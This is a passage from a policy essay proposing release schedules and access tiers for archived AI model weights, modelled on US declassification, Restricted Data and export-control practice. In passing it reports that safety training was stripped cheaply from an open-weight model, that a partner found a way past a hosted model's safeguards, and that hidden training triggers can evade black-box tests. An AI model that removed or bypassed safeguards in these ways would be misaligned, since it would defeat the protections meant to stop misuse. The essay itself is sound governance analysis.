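The document rule also does not address successive versions of a model. OpenAI, for example, updated GPT-4o several times under the same name. If a company publishes the first version of a model while a later version built on the same weights is still in service, it gives away most of the product it is selling. One answer, based on the rule for files, is to count from the last version in the family. The Defense Department's collection from 1944 to 1991 illustrates the danger of this approach, because a company could postpone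 the opening of an old model by issuing small updates. The schedule should therefore limit how long later versions can delay the release of the first.

### Which features suit a weight archive

Opening records without review is the most distinctive feature of the American system and the least suitable for weights. A mistake in a paper file usually exposes one informant or one operation, whereas releasing a weight file exposes the whole model permanently. The 1995 deadline was useful mainly because it made agencies review their records, so a weight archive needs some other penalty for delay. If the keeper has not tested a model by its due date, an outside panel could order the tests at the keeper's expense and decide on release based on the results. Automatic opening would be reasonable only for models so weak that nobody could seriously argue they were dangerous.

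The requirement to apply in advance is easier to carry over to AI models. A year's notice is short for a 25-year closure but long for a three-year one, so six months may be enough. The keeper should have to describe the danger, show its evidence and propose an end date, as an agency does. Later requests should be harder to justify than earlier ones. With a three-year period, decisions would come at three, six and nine years instead of 25, 50 and 75.

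Three of the nine exemptions apply to archived models with little change: those for weapons of mass destruction, weak points in infrastructure, and information closed by law. The exemption for codes could be adapted to cover computer intrusion. The rest concern the work of governments and would rarely apply. Keepers should copy the wording that ties an exemption to present conditions, because a model's danger depends on what people can already do without it.

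The ban on secrecy to avoid embarrassment would work well if applied to companies, since an old model's faults may be what investigators want to see. The ban on secrecy to restrain competition would be harder to apply, because companies, unlike government departments, have a legitimate interest in protecting design secrets. The schedule could allow secrecy on that ground only for techniques the company still uses.

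ISCAP works because the agency asking for secrecy doesn't make the final decision. A panel of AI companies would be a poor substitute because its members would all benefit from long closure periods and might learn one another's secrets while deciding. Researchers, government evaluators and an archivist would have less at stake. A company would need a right to appeal the panel's decisions, but an appeal to its own chief executive would undo the panel's independence.

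The one-year limit on referrals could apply to publishers and other outsiders with a claim on a model. A publisher that licensed text for training, for example, should lose its say if it doesn't reply within a year. But if a government laboratory doesn't reply when asked whether a model contains too much information about nerve agents, it may only be short of staff, so the panel should find another evaluator.

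Exemptions for whole groups of models should be rare. The FBI claimed that all its files needed protection, then dropped the claim once it had looked at them. A company could similarly declare that every model above a certain size must stay closed, but it should have to test each one first.

Presidents set these deadlines and can also move them, as they did in 1999, 2003 and 2009. A company that writes its own schedule would have the same power and more reason to use it. It could limit that power by promising to apply any longer period only to models it has not yet released, so that models already in the archive keep their original dates.

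## Material given no opening date: Restricted Data

The 25-year deadline for automatic declassification does not apply to documents that contain Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons secrets. A bomb design from 1950 could therefore still be secret in 2050 without any agency having to ask a panel for an exemption, as agencies must for information about other weapons of mass destruction. Anyone drafting a schedule for archived models has to decide whether some of them should also be exempt from automatic release.

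### What the Atomic Energy Act closes

Congress created the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. The current rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, define Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

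The word "all" makes the Act unusually broad. *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the government can normally classify only information it owns or controls. The Act, however, applies to nuclear information no matter who produced it. Such information is often called "born secret" because no official has to classify it.

The phrase "born secret" is slightly too strong for the current rules. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification rules on it, and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing.

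Formerly Restricted Data, a second category, is still classified despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed. The Energy and Defense departments move information into this category when they agree that ordinary security rules protect it well enough.

| Category | Who can declassify it | Default deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Department of Energy, jointly with the Department of Defense if the data mainly concern military use | None |
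| Formerly Restricted Data | Departments of Energy and Defense, jointly | None |
| Other classified information | The agency responsible for it | 25 years for permanent records |

### The seven criteria

The department weighs the same seven criteria when it classifies nuclear information and when it considers declassifying it. One is whether the information is already so well known to informed observers that keeping it secret would make the classification system less credible. Four cover the harm publication could do by exposing American weapons to countermeasures, helping another country build or improve a nuclear weapon, helping terrorists, or damaging foreign relations. The other two cover possible benefits to the public, through debate, education and economic growth, and to a government programme, through lower costs or greater public acceptance.

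The rules also tell the department to presume that basic science, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment) and general descriptions of how factories make nuclear material are unclassified. It must presume that detailed weapon designs are secret, "whether in the active stockpile or retired", since the drawings of an old warhead would still help someone build a new one.

This distinction between general explanation and working detail suits AI models. A paper describing how a company built a model is like a general description of a factory, and the weights are like its drawings. A keeper could therefore publish a lot about a model whose weights had no opening date.

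Members of the public can propose that the Department of Energy declassify information. People with access to Restricted Data can challenge its classification, and their agency must reply within 60 days. But final appeals go to a department official. The interagency panel that hears appeals over other classified records has no authority over Restricted Data.

### How nuclear information has been opened

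The Department of Energy does release nuclear information, one decision at a time. *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists the decisions that department staff could find. The entries copy the wording of old guides and memos, and according to the foreword, some are terse and unexplained. Even so, the reasons for three of the declassifications are fairly clear.

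- **Facts already in print, 1946.** In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, asked the scientist Richard Tolman to work out what could be released. One of the first entries based on the Tolman committee's work covers the contents of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account of the project that the government had already published. Another covers findings that scientists outside the project had published. Secrecy could no longer protect either.
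- **Fusion reactors, 1959.** In 1955 the government acknowledged only that it was interested in controlled fusion and where the work was going on. Four years later it declassified everything about the programme. The entry gives no reason, but the research was aimed at a power station, and the rules still presume that this kind of fusion work is unclassified.
- **The reviews of the 1990s.** The foreword says that the end of the Cold War and the break-up of the Soviet Union allowed officials to reconsider what they kept secret. One large review produced so many decisions that the department expected few more to follow.

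All three openings followed a change in what other people knew, what the information was for, or who the enemy was, and none depended on the age of the documents.

Declassifying a fact does not open every document that mentions it, because reviewers must still delete whatever else is secret. For decades, news of these decisions went mainly to classification officers rather than the public, and the department first published its list in 1994. The eighth edition, dated January 2002, was the last. Officials marked it for official use only, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) announced its release after a freedom of information request. The department continued to declassify information after that edition. In 2004, for example, it declassified the number of strategic warheads deployed at the end of 2003, according to documents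 posted by the Federation of American Scientists.

### The search through everyone else's files

Nuclear secrets also turn up in ordinary files. A diplomat's report on a military base might mention the weapons stored there, and a reviewer at the State Department might not realise that the sentence was Formerly Restricted Data. Such oversights became a serious worry after President Clinton's 1995 order pushed agencies to declassify huge quantities of old records.

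Congress responded with the Kyl-Lott amendment in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999. It required a plan to stop agencies from releasing nuclear secrets by accident. Reviewers had to check records page by page unless the records were highly unlikely to contain such secrets. According to the text in OpenJurist's *Part B*, the plan also had to cover reviewers' training, the use of software to find nuclear information, disputes between agencies, and the money and staff required. The Secretary of Energy must report accidental releases to Congress. The public copy of the Department of Energy's *Eighth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* has passages removed.

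A related law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2671*, makes the department check its own national security documents for Restricted Data before releasing them.

The main burden was skilled labour. Agencies had to train reviewers to recognise a subject that many of them seldom met, then have them read files that mostly had nothing to do with it. Researchers also had to wait longer. An agency that ignores an ordinary referral eventually loses its claim to secrecy. But if a reviewer suspects that a page contains data in either nuclear category, the page cannot be declassified automatically until the Energy or Defense department rules on it, so an unanswered referral keeps it closed.

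An AI company that closed a model without an opening date would need to do its own search for other models with the same abilities. These might include a smaller model distilled from the closed one, an earlier saved version of the weights, or a fine-tuned copy that another team had prepared for release. If the company checked only the closed model, it could publish what it meant to keep secret. It should list the related models when it closes the original, while its staff still remember them.

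### The arguments for and against a class with no date

The case for permanent closure is that physics doesn't change. A design that produced a nuclear explosion in 1955 would still produce one today, and nobody can fix the weakness it exploits the way an engineer can fix a faulty cipher machine, so any fixed period would be arbitrary. Closure with no opening date is also safer if records are forgotten. If an agency misses a 25-year deadline, its secrets may open without review, whereas a forgotten weapon design stays closed.

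Forgetting is also the strongest argument against such a class. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years and declassify any subject that no longer meets the criteria, so critics are not quite right when they sometimes suggest that nobody has to look at Restricted Data again. But the guides list subjects, and no similar duty applies to the documents themselves. The Code of Federal Regulations says only that agencies "should" periodically review holdings that interest the public and are likely to open. A historian who wants a file has to request it, often without knowing that it exists.

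Old judgements also go out of date. In 2003 a technical panel at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, wrote that earlier decisions "might have taken a slightly different direction" if officials had foreseen the post-Cold War world more clearly. The remark, published by the Federation of American Scientists, could support more secrecy or less, but either way someone has to revisit the decisions.

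For models, it is better to set a review date than an opening date. The department's five-year interval would be too long because the open-weight lag is so short. An annual review would fit better, and it could be brief if the keeper published the result and gave a reason for any continued closure. If the keeper missed a review, the outside panel could order one, as it would for an overdue test, and the model would stay closed in the meantime.

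### Which models might qualify

Two announcements in 2026 suggest which archived models a company might give no opening date. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety framework.

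Help with biological weapons is the closest match to a bomb design. A method of making a pathogen more dangerous cannot be patched like a software flaw, and new vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Knowledge may matter even more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Someone with a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, while much of the equipment for biology is in ordinary laboratories.

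Cyber ability becomes outdated faster. A flaw in a program loses most of its value to attackers once the owner repairs it, and defenders can use newer models to find flaws first. But a model that is good at finding flaws can also search software written after it was trained. Even so, its advantage over other tools should shrink, so a Critical rating is a reason for a long closure with regular reviews, but a poor reason for one with no opening date.

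Companies also designed their thresholds for choosing safeguards for models they host, and those safeguards are lost when the weights are published. If the CB-2 threshold decided which models had no opening date, Mythos 5 would fall outside the class, even though Anthropic believes that the model without safeguards would give real help to capable attackers. Those attackers are also the people most likely to have the hardware to run it. The test for a closed class should therefore measure the model with its safeguards off.

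Under the nuclear rules, many unclassified facts can become classified together if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. Officials call this classification by compilation. They do not mark individual parts of such a document as secret or harmless, because the danger comes from the whole. Even if it was trained only on public text, a model that has absorbed thousands of papers and can explain how they fit together is a compilation of this kind, and nobody can cut the dangerous part out of the weight file.

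The criterion about widely known information, by contrast, supports release. Once downloadable models give the same help, keeping an old one secret protects nobody. A model should therefore enter the class only if its unguarded version could help cause mass casualties and the public cannot already get similar help elsewhere. It should leave when either condition no longer holds. Mythos 5 and Astra were both new in 2026, and a judgement made at launch may be wrong by the time a company retires the model, so the keeper should repeat it then.

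### When the secret belongs to a private company

A keeper can make these decisions itself unless a government intervenes. The Atomic Energy Act provides a rare precedent for a state closing information that a company developed. From 1992 an Australian company, Silex Systems, worked on SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, and in 1996 an American company, USEC, bought the right to develop it. In June 2001 the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal, carried a notice that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data.

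The notice appeared because of a rule the department adopted in 1998, after public interest groups objected to classifying private work at all. Secrecy News (2001) reported that the rule reserved the decision for the two most senior officials and required them to put it in writing and announce it. The owners of SILEX did not contest the classification, which is unsurprising because a company hoping to sell an enrichment process has its own reasons to keep the details from competitors.

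SILEX was probably not the first such case. Former and current officials told the Federation of American Scientists about another laser enrichment technology and about fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, told anyone who had demonstrated a new method of separating isotopes to report it.

The Act could in principle apply to an AI model that reproduced detailed nuclear weapon designs, since the definition does not depend on the form the data take. It would not cover a model whose danger came from information about viruses or software, because no equivalent statute makes such information secret from the moment it is created.

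### The export control order of June 2026

The US government used a different power against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

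The order came as an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, usually about specific customers. A ban on every foreign national was unprecedented.

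The legal basis was doubtful for a model that people use over the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, although the order covered everyone else too. It also questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. The user sees an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The government might reply that a competitor can distil a model from enough answers, but under the rules it is not an export to give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though an expert can, with much effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

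The position on weights is much clearer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Posting an archived model's weights for anyone to download would send them abroad, so a government would have a stronger case for stopping the release than it had in June. A control on weights could also bar a company's foreign staff from handling the file, including researchers testing it before release.

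Export rules generally leave out software that is already widely available, so the power is of little use once people have downloaded the weights. Lawyers would probably disagree about whether a company could escape an existing order by publishing the weights. A cautious keeper would assume that it could not, and would ask for a licence or wait.

Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The letter did not explain the concern in detail, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. According to the Cyprus Mail, the government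 lifted its curbs on Fable 5 within weeks, after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted American organisations.

A government may not need a formal order to delay a model's release. The same report says that OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 after requests from US officials and first gave it to vetted partners, whose details it shared with the officials. A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill might quietly postpone opening an old model after a similar request.

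The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced models on the US export control list, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, effective on 19 November 2026, formally removed the entry. Without a listed control, the government would have to rely on letters to individual companies, and a keeper could not look up in advance which archived models need a licence.

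The June order was less open than the SILEX decision. When the Secretary of Energy closed part of SILEX, a private invention, the rules required a personal decision and a public notice, even if the notice revealed no details. The public learned of the letter to Anthropic because the company announced it and Bloomberg later published the text. If a similar letter stopped the release of an obscure archived model, the due date might pass, as it did for Grok 3, and outsiders would not know whether the company or the government was responsible.

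A schedule cannot override a government order, but the keeper should promise to mark a model on its public list as closed by government order whenever the law allows, and to ask at every review whether the order still applies. An order should not restart a model's closure period. Otherwise an order meant to last a few weeks could delay an opening by years.

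## Limited access before full opening

Archives give some people access to closed records long before the public. They review individual items on request, tell people what the records contain about them, and admit approved researchers under supervision. The keeper of an AI model could offer much the same access while its weights stay closed, whether for years or with no opening date.

### Asking for a closed record

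Anyone in the world can make a freedom of information request for a closed British record. The National Archives' *Making a Freedom of Information request* explains that the online catalogue has a request button beside the description of each closed record. The archive normally has 20 working days to answer, and 10 more if it needs to consult other departments. It does not charge for the decision, but it can refuse a request that would cost more than £450 to answer or that repeats an earlier one. Anyone it turns down can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, Britain's information regulator.

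The American equivalent for classified records is mandatory declassification review. According to the U.S. National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR)*, a request can be for a document of any age but must describe it well enough for staff to find it. An agency can refuse to review a whole series of files, or information it has already reviewed in the past two years. Otherwise its staff review the document line by line and release what is no longer secret. The process does not cover Restricted Data or the current president's papers.

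Official sources differ on who may make a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) limits requests to US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, while the National Archives says any individual or entity may make one. The National Archives is probably right, because its staff oversee the system.

A requester has to choose between mandatory declassification review and the US Freedom of Information Act. ISCAP, the panel that approves exemptions, hears appeals over declassification reviews, but the U.S. National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals* says the panel cannot consider refusals under the Act. Those refusals are appealed to the courts, which do not hear appeals over declassification reviews, according to FOIA Wiki's *Mandatory Declassification Review*.

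The review system favours people who already know the files. LLRX's *Unlocking History* objects that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, as one would expect when requesters have to name the document.

A keeper cannot release part of a weight file, but could still accept two kinds of request. Someone could ask for an early review of a particular model, as long as nobody had reviewed it recently. Someone could also submit questions for the keeper to put to the closed model, and the keeper could read the answers and release the harmless ones. Those answers might be enough for a historian studying how chatbots described an election in 2024.

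### Access for the people in the records, and for researchers

People who appear in closed US census returns can pay the Census Bureau to find their entries and send them an official transcript. Heirs and legal representatives can also apply, with proof of their standing. People often want a transcript to prove their age or place of birth. The closure is meant to protect the people recorded, so there is little reason to withhold their own entries from them.

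The nearest equivalent for an archived model is a test. Someone who fears that the model can reveal their address could ask the keeper to check and report the result.

Researchers can use closed census data at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. They need project approval and a background check, and they swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking it carries up to five years in prison. They work at terminals while the data stay on the Bureau's servers. Before they take any results away, staff check whether the figures could identify someone, but don't judge the conclusions.

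### Four levels of access to weights

A keeper has four main ways to let outsiders use an archived model:

| Level | Research it allows | What can leak | Who pays | Can the keeper end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through a hosted service | Repeating old experiments, comparing models' answers | Harmful answers, some design details | Keeper, who can charge users | Yes, at once |
| Supervised experiments on the keeper's premises | Studying how the model works inside, retraining it | Design secrets, ways around safeguards, at worst the weights | Keeper, for machines and staff | Yes, but visitors remember what they learned |
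| Copies lent to vetted institutions | Almost anything | The whole model | Borrower, for hardware and security | Only on paper |
| Public download | Anything, by anyone | The whole model, to everyone | Each user | No |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines the first two levels. It covers outside testers who look for dangerous abilities in new models, but the methods would be the same for old ones. Testers who question a model through a hosted service have what the paper calls black-box access, because they see only the answers. This method can uncover dangerous abilities, but nobody can try every possible question, and it is unreliable at finding hidden triggers planted in training.

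Repeating an experiment also requires the same model each time. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a hosted model can change without notice, so a keeper should freeze the archived version and say so. They also note that hosting lets the keeper check users' identities, limit their queries and block them. Anthropic has these controls over Claude Opus 3, which it still hosts.

Even a hosted service can reveal secret details of a model's design. Some services show the probability that the model assigned to each word it chose. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used these probabilities to deduce a model's size and internal structure. A keeper that still uses the design should hide the probabilities, though researchers would lose a more precise measure of the model's abilities.

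Supervised experiments also let researchers examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result). Researchers can also retrain a copy to test for abilities that its refusals normally hide. Charnock and colleagues call this full access white-box access and expect it to give the most accurate results. It is also the riskiest form of supervised work, because a determined visitor might reconstruct part of the weights from the data it exposes.

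A keeper of archived models could borrow protections from other industries, including temporary accounts that switch themselves off, escorts, staff screening and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for heavily guarded models, would put the weights and any study of their internals on isolated networks, each inside a single building. It allows lower-risk models to run elsewhere, so a keeper could relax these arrangements as an old model became less dangerous. For visitors from a rival company, a keeper could use the "clean teams" described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose members see confidential information but take no part in their employer's competitive decisions.

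Staff time is likely to be the main constraint on supervised work, because someone has to set up the access, watch the visitors and check what they take away. But researchers could have months with an archived model, since there is no launch to delay. Companies are reluctant to delay launches, and outside testers had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

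Researchers who borrow a copy of a model can work without the keeper's supervision, but they need their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision, with room for its longest inputs, takes 12 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000 before servers. Retraining all its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or 41 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $25,000 per processor, they would cost just over $1 million. Universities would have to share equipment or rent it, and the weights could also leak from a rented machine.

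Unlike the borrower of a book, the borrower of a model can also return it and still have a copy. The keeper can demand deletion and sue over a breach, but it can't check every disk, and one leaked copy could end up on a public website.

Once a model is available for public download, its keeper can no longer monitor use, investigate abuse or update the safeguards on downloaded copies, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model. Harm may also come from people who did not remove the safeguards themselves, since a professional team can strip them and post the result for ordinary users to run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

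### Staged release: GPT-2 and GLM-5.3

OpenAI tried opening a model in stages in 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes, and it published the smallest first:

| Month in 2019 | Weights published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to look for problems. In May it also published samples of text from all four sizes, including the two it was still holding back. Others could use the samples to study the models' biases, or to train themselves or their software to recognise machine-written text. If serious problems had appeared, OpenAI could have stopped before publishing the next size.

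Since then, "staged release" has been used more loosely, usually for offering a hosted model to a few users before everyone else. The older sense suits an archive better. A keeper with several sizes of a retired model could publish samples from all of them immediately and open the smallest first. If the small model's release caused no problems, that would be only weak evidence that a larger one was safe to release, because the larger one may be able to do things the small one can't.

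The Chinese company Z.ai recently went through the stages much faster. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access, and on 28 August it published the weights. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release, but Z.ai staff helped write their framework, so their assessment is hardly independent. Unless the partners started before the announcement, they had about ten working days, half of what the EU code recommends for testing.

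An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers and a general description of the design first, then offering hosted access, and publishing the weights last, once people understood the model's safety better. This is the usual order, and an archive could sensibly follow it over years, starting with documents such as Anthropic's reports on its retired models.

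### The proposal for tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a general system of this kind. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the choice between fully open and fully closed models. They dated the paper July 2025, and it appeared as a preprint in February 2026. A developer would have to show that a model was safe enough for a given degree of openness. There would be four outcomes:

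- **Open download** for most models.
- **Vetted download** for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with checked credentials could get the weights.
- **A sandbox**, where people use the model without being able to reach the weights.
- **No release** for models that cannot be opened safely in any form.

The vetted tier is modeled on dbGaP, the US government's collection of genetic and health data from many studies, and UK Biobank, which holds data from half a million volunteers. Both require researchers to get approval and follow security rules. The comparison works well for deciding who gets access but less well for the consequences of a leak, because a leaked genetic file exposes the people in it, while a leaked AI model can also be used by strangers. If one organization held many models, approved institutions would still have a reason to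 be careful, because a university that let one leak could be refused access to the others.

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods. Formal international standards would be better in principle, but they take too long to write. The institutes would need permanent advice from specialists in fields such as chemistry and biology, much as a scientific board advises the body that enforces the international ban on chemical weapons. Models already published could remain available.

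The paper bases its argument for common thresholds on a comparison from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept its weights closed. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but outsiders had no common test to check this.

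The proposal leaves details such as numerical thresholds to others, and it assigns models to tiers when developers release them. It accepts that better tracing or watermarking might eventually allow the release of more capable models, but it has no procedure for moving a particular model from one tier to the next as it ages. Tse and colleagues come closer to one, since they would judge a release partly by how well society can absorb the harm at the time. A model could therefore be too risky to publish one year and acceptable a few years later without any change to its weights.

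### Who chooses the researchers

At every level of access short of public download, the model's holder decides who may study it. A company could admit friendly academics and turn away critics, or approve only the projects most likely to make the model look good. It could also use a confidentiality agreement to block an embarrassing paper. Archives have had this problem too. Under the 1952 census agreement, the Archivist decided whether a searcher was respectable enough to see the records.

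Toh and Jain divide AI systems into three tiers, with open weights for learning, registered or monitored use for much research and development, and access to frontier systems only for vetted organisations. A national AI safety institute or similar body, rather than the companies themselves, would assign each system to a tier, because companies that grade themselves face no independent check and thresholds written into law are slow and coarse. This would stop a company from writing the rules to suit itself, but somebody would still have to judge each application, and a government institute can have favourites too.

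Archives now rely on published criteria and a right of appeal. Under the federal rules on eCFR, when the US National Archives refuses a declassification request, it must explain the refusal in writing, citing a listed category, and tell the requester how to appeal. Decisions by the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) since 2012 are searchable online, so later applicants can see how the panel has interpreted the criteria. In a 2026 judgment on Open Court Data, a British tribunal dismissed The National Archives' appeal against the Information Commissioner and ordered it to disclose information it had withheld. The tribunal put part of its reasoning in a closed annex, a method that lets an outside body review secret information without publishing it.

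Appeals can be very slow, however. The person in the British case had made the request in February 2024. In the United States, a requester may have to wait a year for a first decision and 180 days for the agency's answer to an appeal before going to ISCAP, which has no deadline. Those two waits total about eighteen months, half of a three-year closure period. A model archive would do better to copy the British limit of 20 working days for a first answer and set a similar limit for appeals.

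The criteria for granting access should cover the applicant's security arrangements, the purpose of the work and whether a lower level of access would be enough, but not whether the applicant has criticised the company. Staff could check a paper for leaked secrets but not veto its findings, as at the census data centres.

An appeal body should be able to order a keeper to answer a researcher's questions or admit them for supervised work, because the keeper can cut off access if the researcher abuses it. It should not be able to order the keeper to lend a copy despite a documented security objection, because nobody could reverse that decision.

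## Opening on a date or on an event

Supervised access lets a few people in while the weights stay closed, so a schedule still has to state what ends the closure. A time trigger ends it on a set date, and an event trigger ends it when a specified event happens. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but whoever picks it has to guess how long the danger will last. An event can be tied to the danger itself, but someone has to notice that it has happened, and it may never happen.

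### What American officials write on a secret

The president's 2009 order on secrecy, reproduced in ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), allows declassification on either a date or an event. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the directive that binds agencies to the order, requires officials to look first for a date or event less than ten years away that matches the end of the secret's sensitivity. If there is none, they set a fixed date at ten years or at most 25. In practice, an official can use an event only for a short-lived secret.

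Each document carries a "Declassify On" line. The directive's sample entries include "20201014", meaning 14 October 2020, and "Completion of Operation". It requires events to be "reasonably definite and foreseeable". When the date or event arrives, the information is automatically declassified unless an official has already extended its classification.

An event is harder to use than a date once copies have spread. Someone who finds an old paper marked 14 October 2020 knows at once that the date has passed, but if the paper is marked "Completion of Operation", the reader has to find out whether the operation ended, and the people who ran it may have retired.

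The order has stricter wording for secrets kept beyond 25 years, requiring the exemption to end on a specific date or a "specific and independently verifiable event". When a secret will last only three years, it matters little that only the agency knows when its operation finished. After 25 years, the agency is asking for an exception to the general rule, and if it alone can tell whether the event has occurred, it can prolong the secrecy by staying silent. An exemption could therefore end "when the last aircraft carrying the radar leaves service", since outsiders can usually find out when an air force retires a plane, but not "when the radar is no longer sensitive", which only the agency can judge.

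### The marking that left the date to the agency

American officials once had a third option. President Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) let them write "Originating Agency's Determination Required", or OADR, on a document in place of a date or event. The agency that had created the document would decide later when to open it.

OADR was partly a reaction to a date that came too soon. President Carter's 1978 order had told officials to open most information after six years. GAO's *Classified Information* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how officials avoided this limit. They used it less than 10% of the time, extended the period to twenty years in about two-thirds of cases, and for most of the rest wrote "review in 6 years", which the order did not provide for. ISOO and the agencies also thought that some information was opening while it still needed protection.

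Officials soon used the new marking, OADR, out of habit. From fiscal 1988, they put a date or event on only 7% of documents, although ISOO believed they could have done so for 10% to 18%. The auditors read 120 documents from a Pentagon policy office and found that 97 carried OADR, 11 carried a date or event, and 12 had no opening instruction. They found OADR on travel plans and personnel appointments as often as on intelligence. Staff said that many of their computers filled it in by default.

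OADR also spread from one document to the next, because anyone who drew on a paper marked OADR had to copy the marking. Nearly nine in ten of the derived Pentagon documents in the sample had inherited it. Papers piled up waiting for individual decisions, and officials would not look at most of these papers for thirty years. By late 1992 the US National Archives had about 304 million pages awaiting review. It thought only about a tenth were classified, but agencies had sent secret and open papers mixed together, so archivists had to treat them all as secret.

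When people did ask for an early review, more than 90% of the pages opened in full or in part. Requesters choose documents they expect to get, so the figure may not hold for the whole queue. Even so, such a high rate is hard to reconcile with a marking meant for secrets with no foreseeable release date.

ISOO (1994) listed the proposal to return to fixed dates among twelve issues that most divided advocates of access from advocates of protection. President Clinton's 1995 order still abolished OADR, from 14 October of that year. ISOO's *1996 Report to the President* (1997) found that officials set 51% of their new secrets to open within ten years. The share had been around 7%, and the rise was too large to be explained only by the near-disappearance from the count of the CIA, which had made about a third of decisions to classify the year before. By fiscal 2011 the share was 70%, according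 to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012).

ISOO (2009) had to remind agencies that their authority to use the old marking, OADR, had ended more than 13 years earlier. It told staff who were working from an undated document with the marking, and could not reach its author, to use 14 October 2020 as the declassification date, 25 years after the marking was last valid.

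A promise to release a model "when we judge it safe" leaves the timing to the company, just as the old American marking OADR ("Originating Agency's Determination Required") left declassification to the agency that classified the document. If the company cannot name a date or an event, the schedule should supply a default date, as the American rules now do.

### Events that open private papers, presidential files and source code

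A death is the oldest event trigger in archives. In 1956 Emily Hale gave Princeton University more than a thousand letters that the poet T. S. Eliot had written to her, on condition that the library keep them sealed until fifty years after both had died. Eliot died in 1965 and Hale in October 1969, and Princeton opened the letters in January 2020. Death is a practical trigger because it is certain, leaves a public record, and can't be postponed to keep records closed. The archive still has to learn of the death, which is easy for a famous poet but much harder for a donor who moved abroad. For people it can't trace, an archive can assume a lifespan, as British archivists do with personal files.

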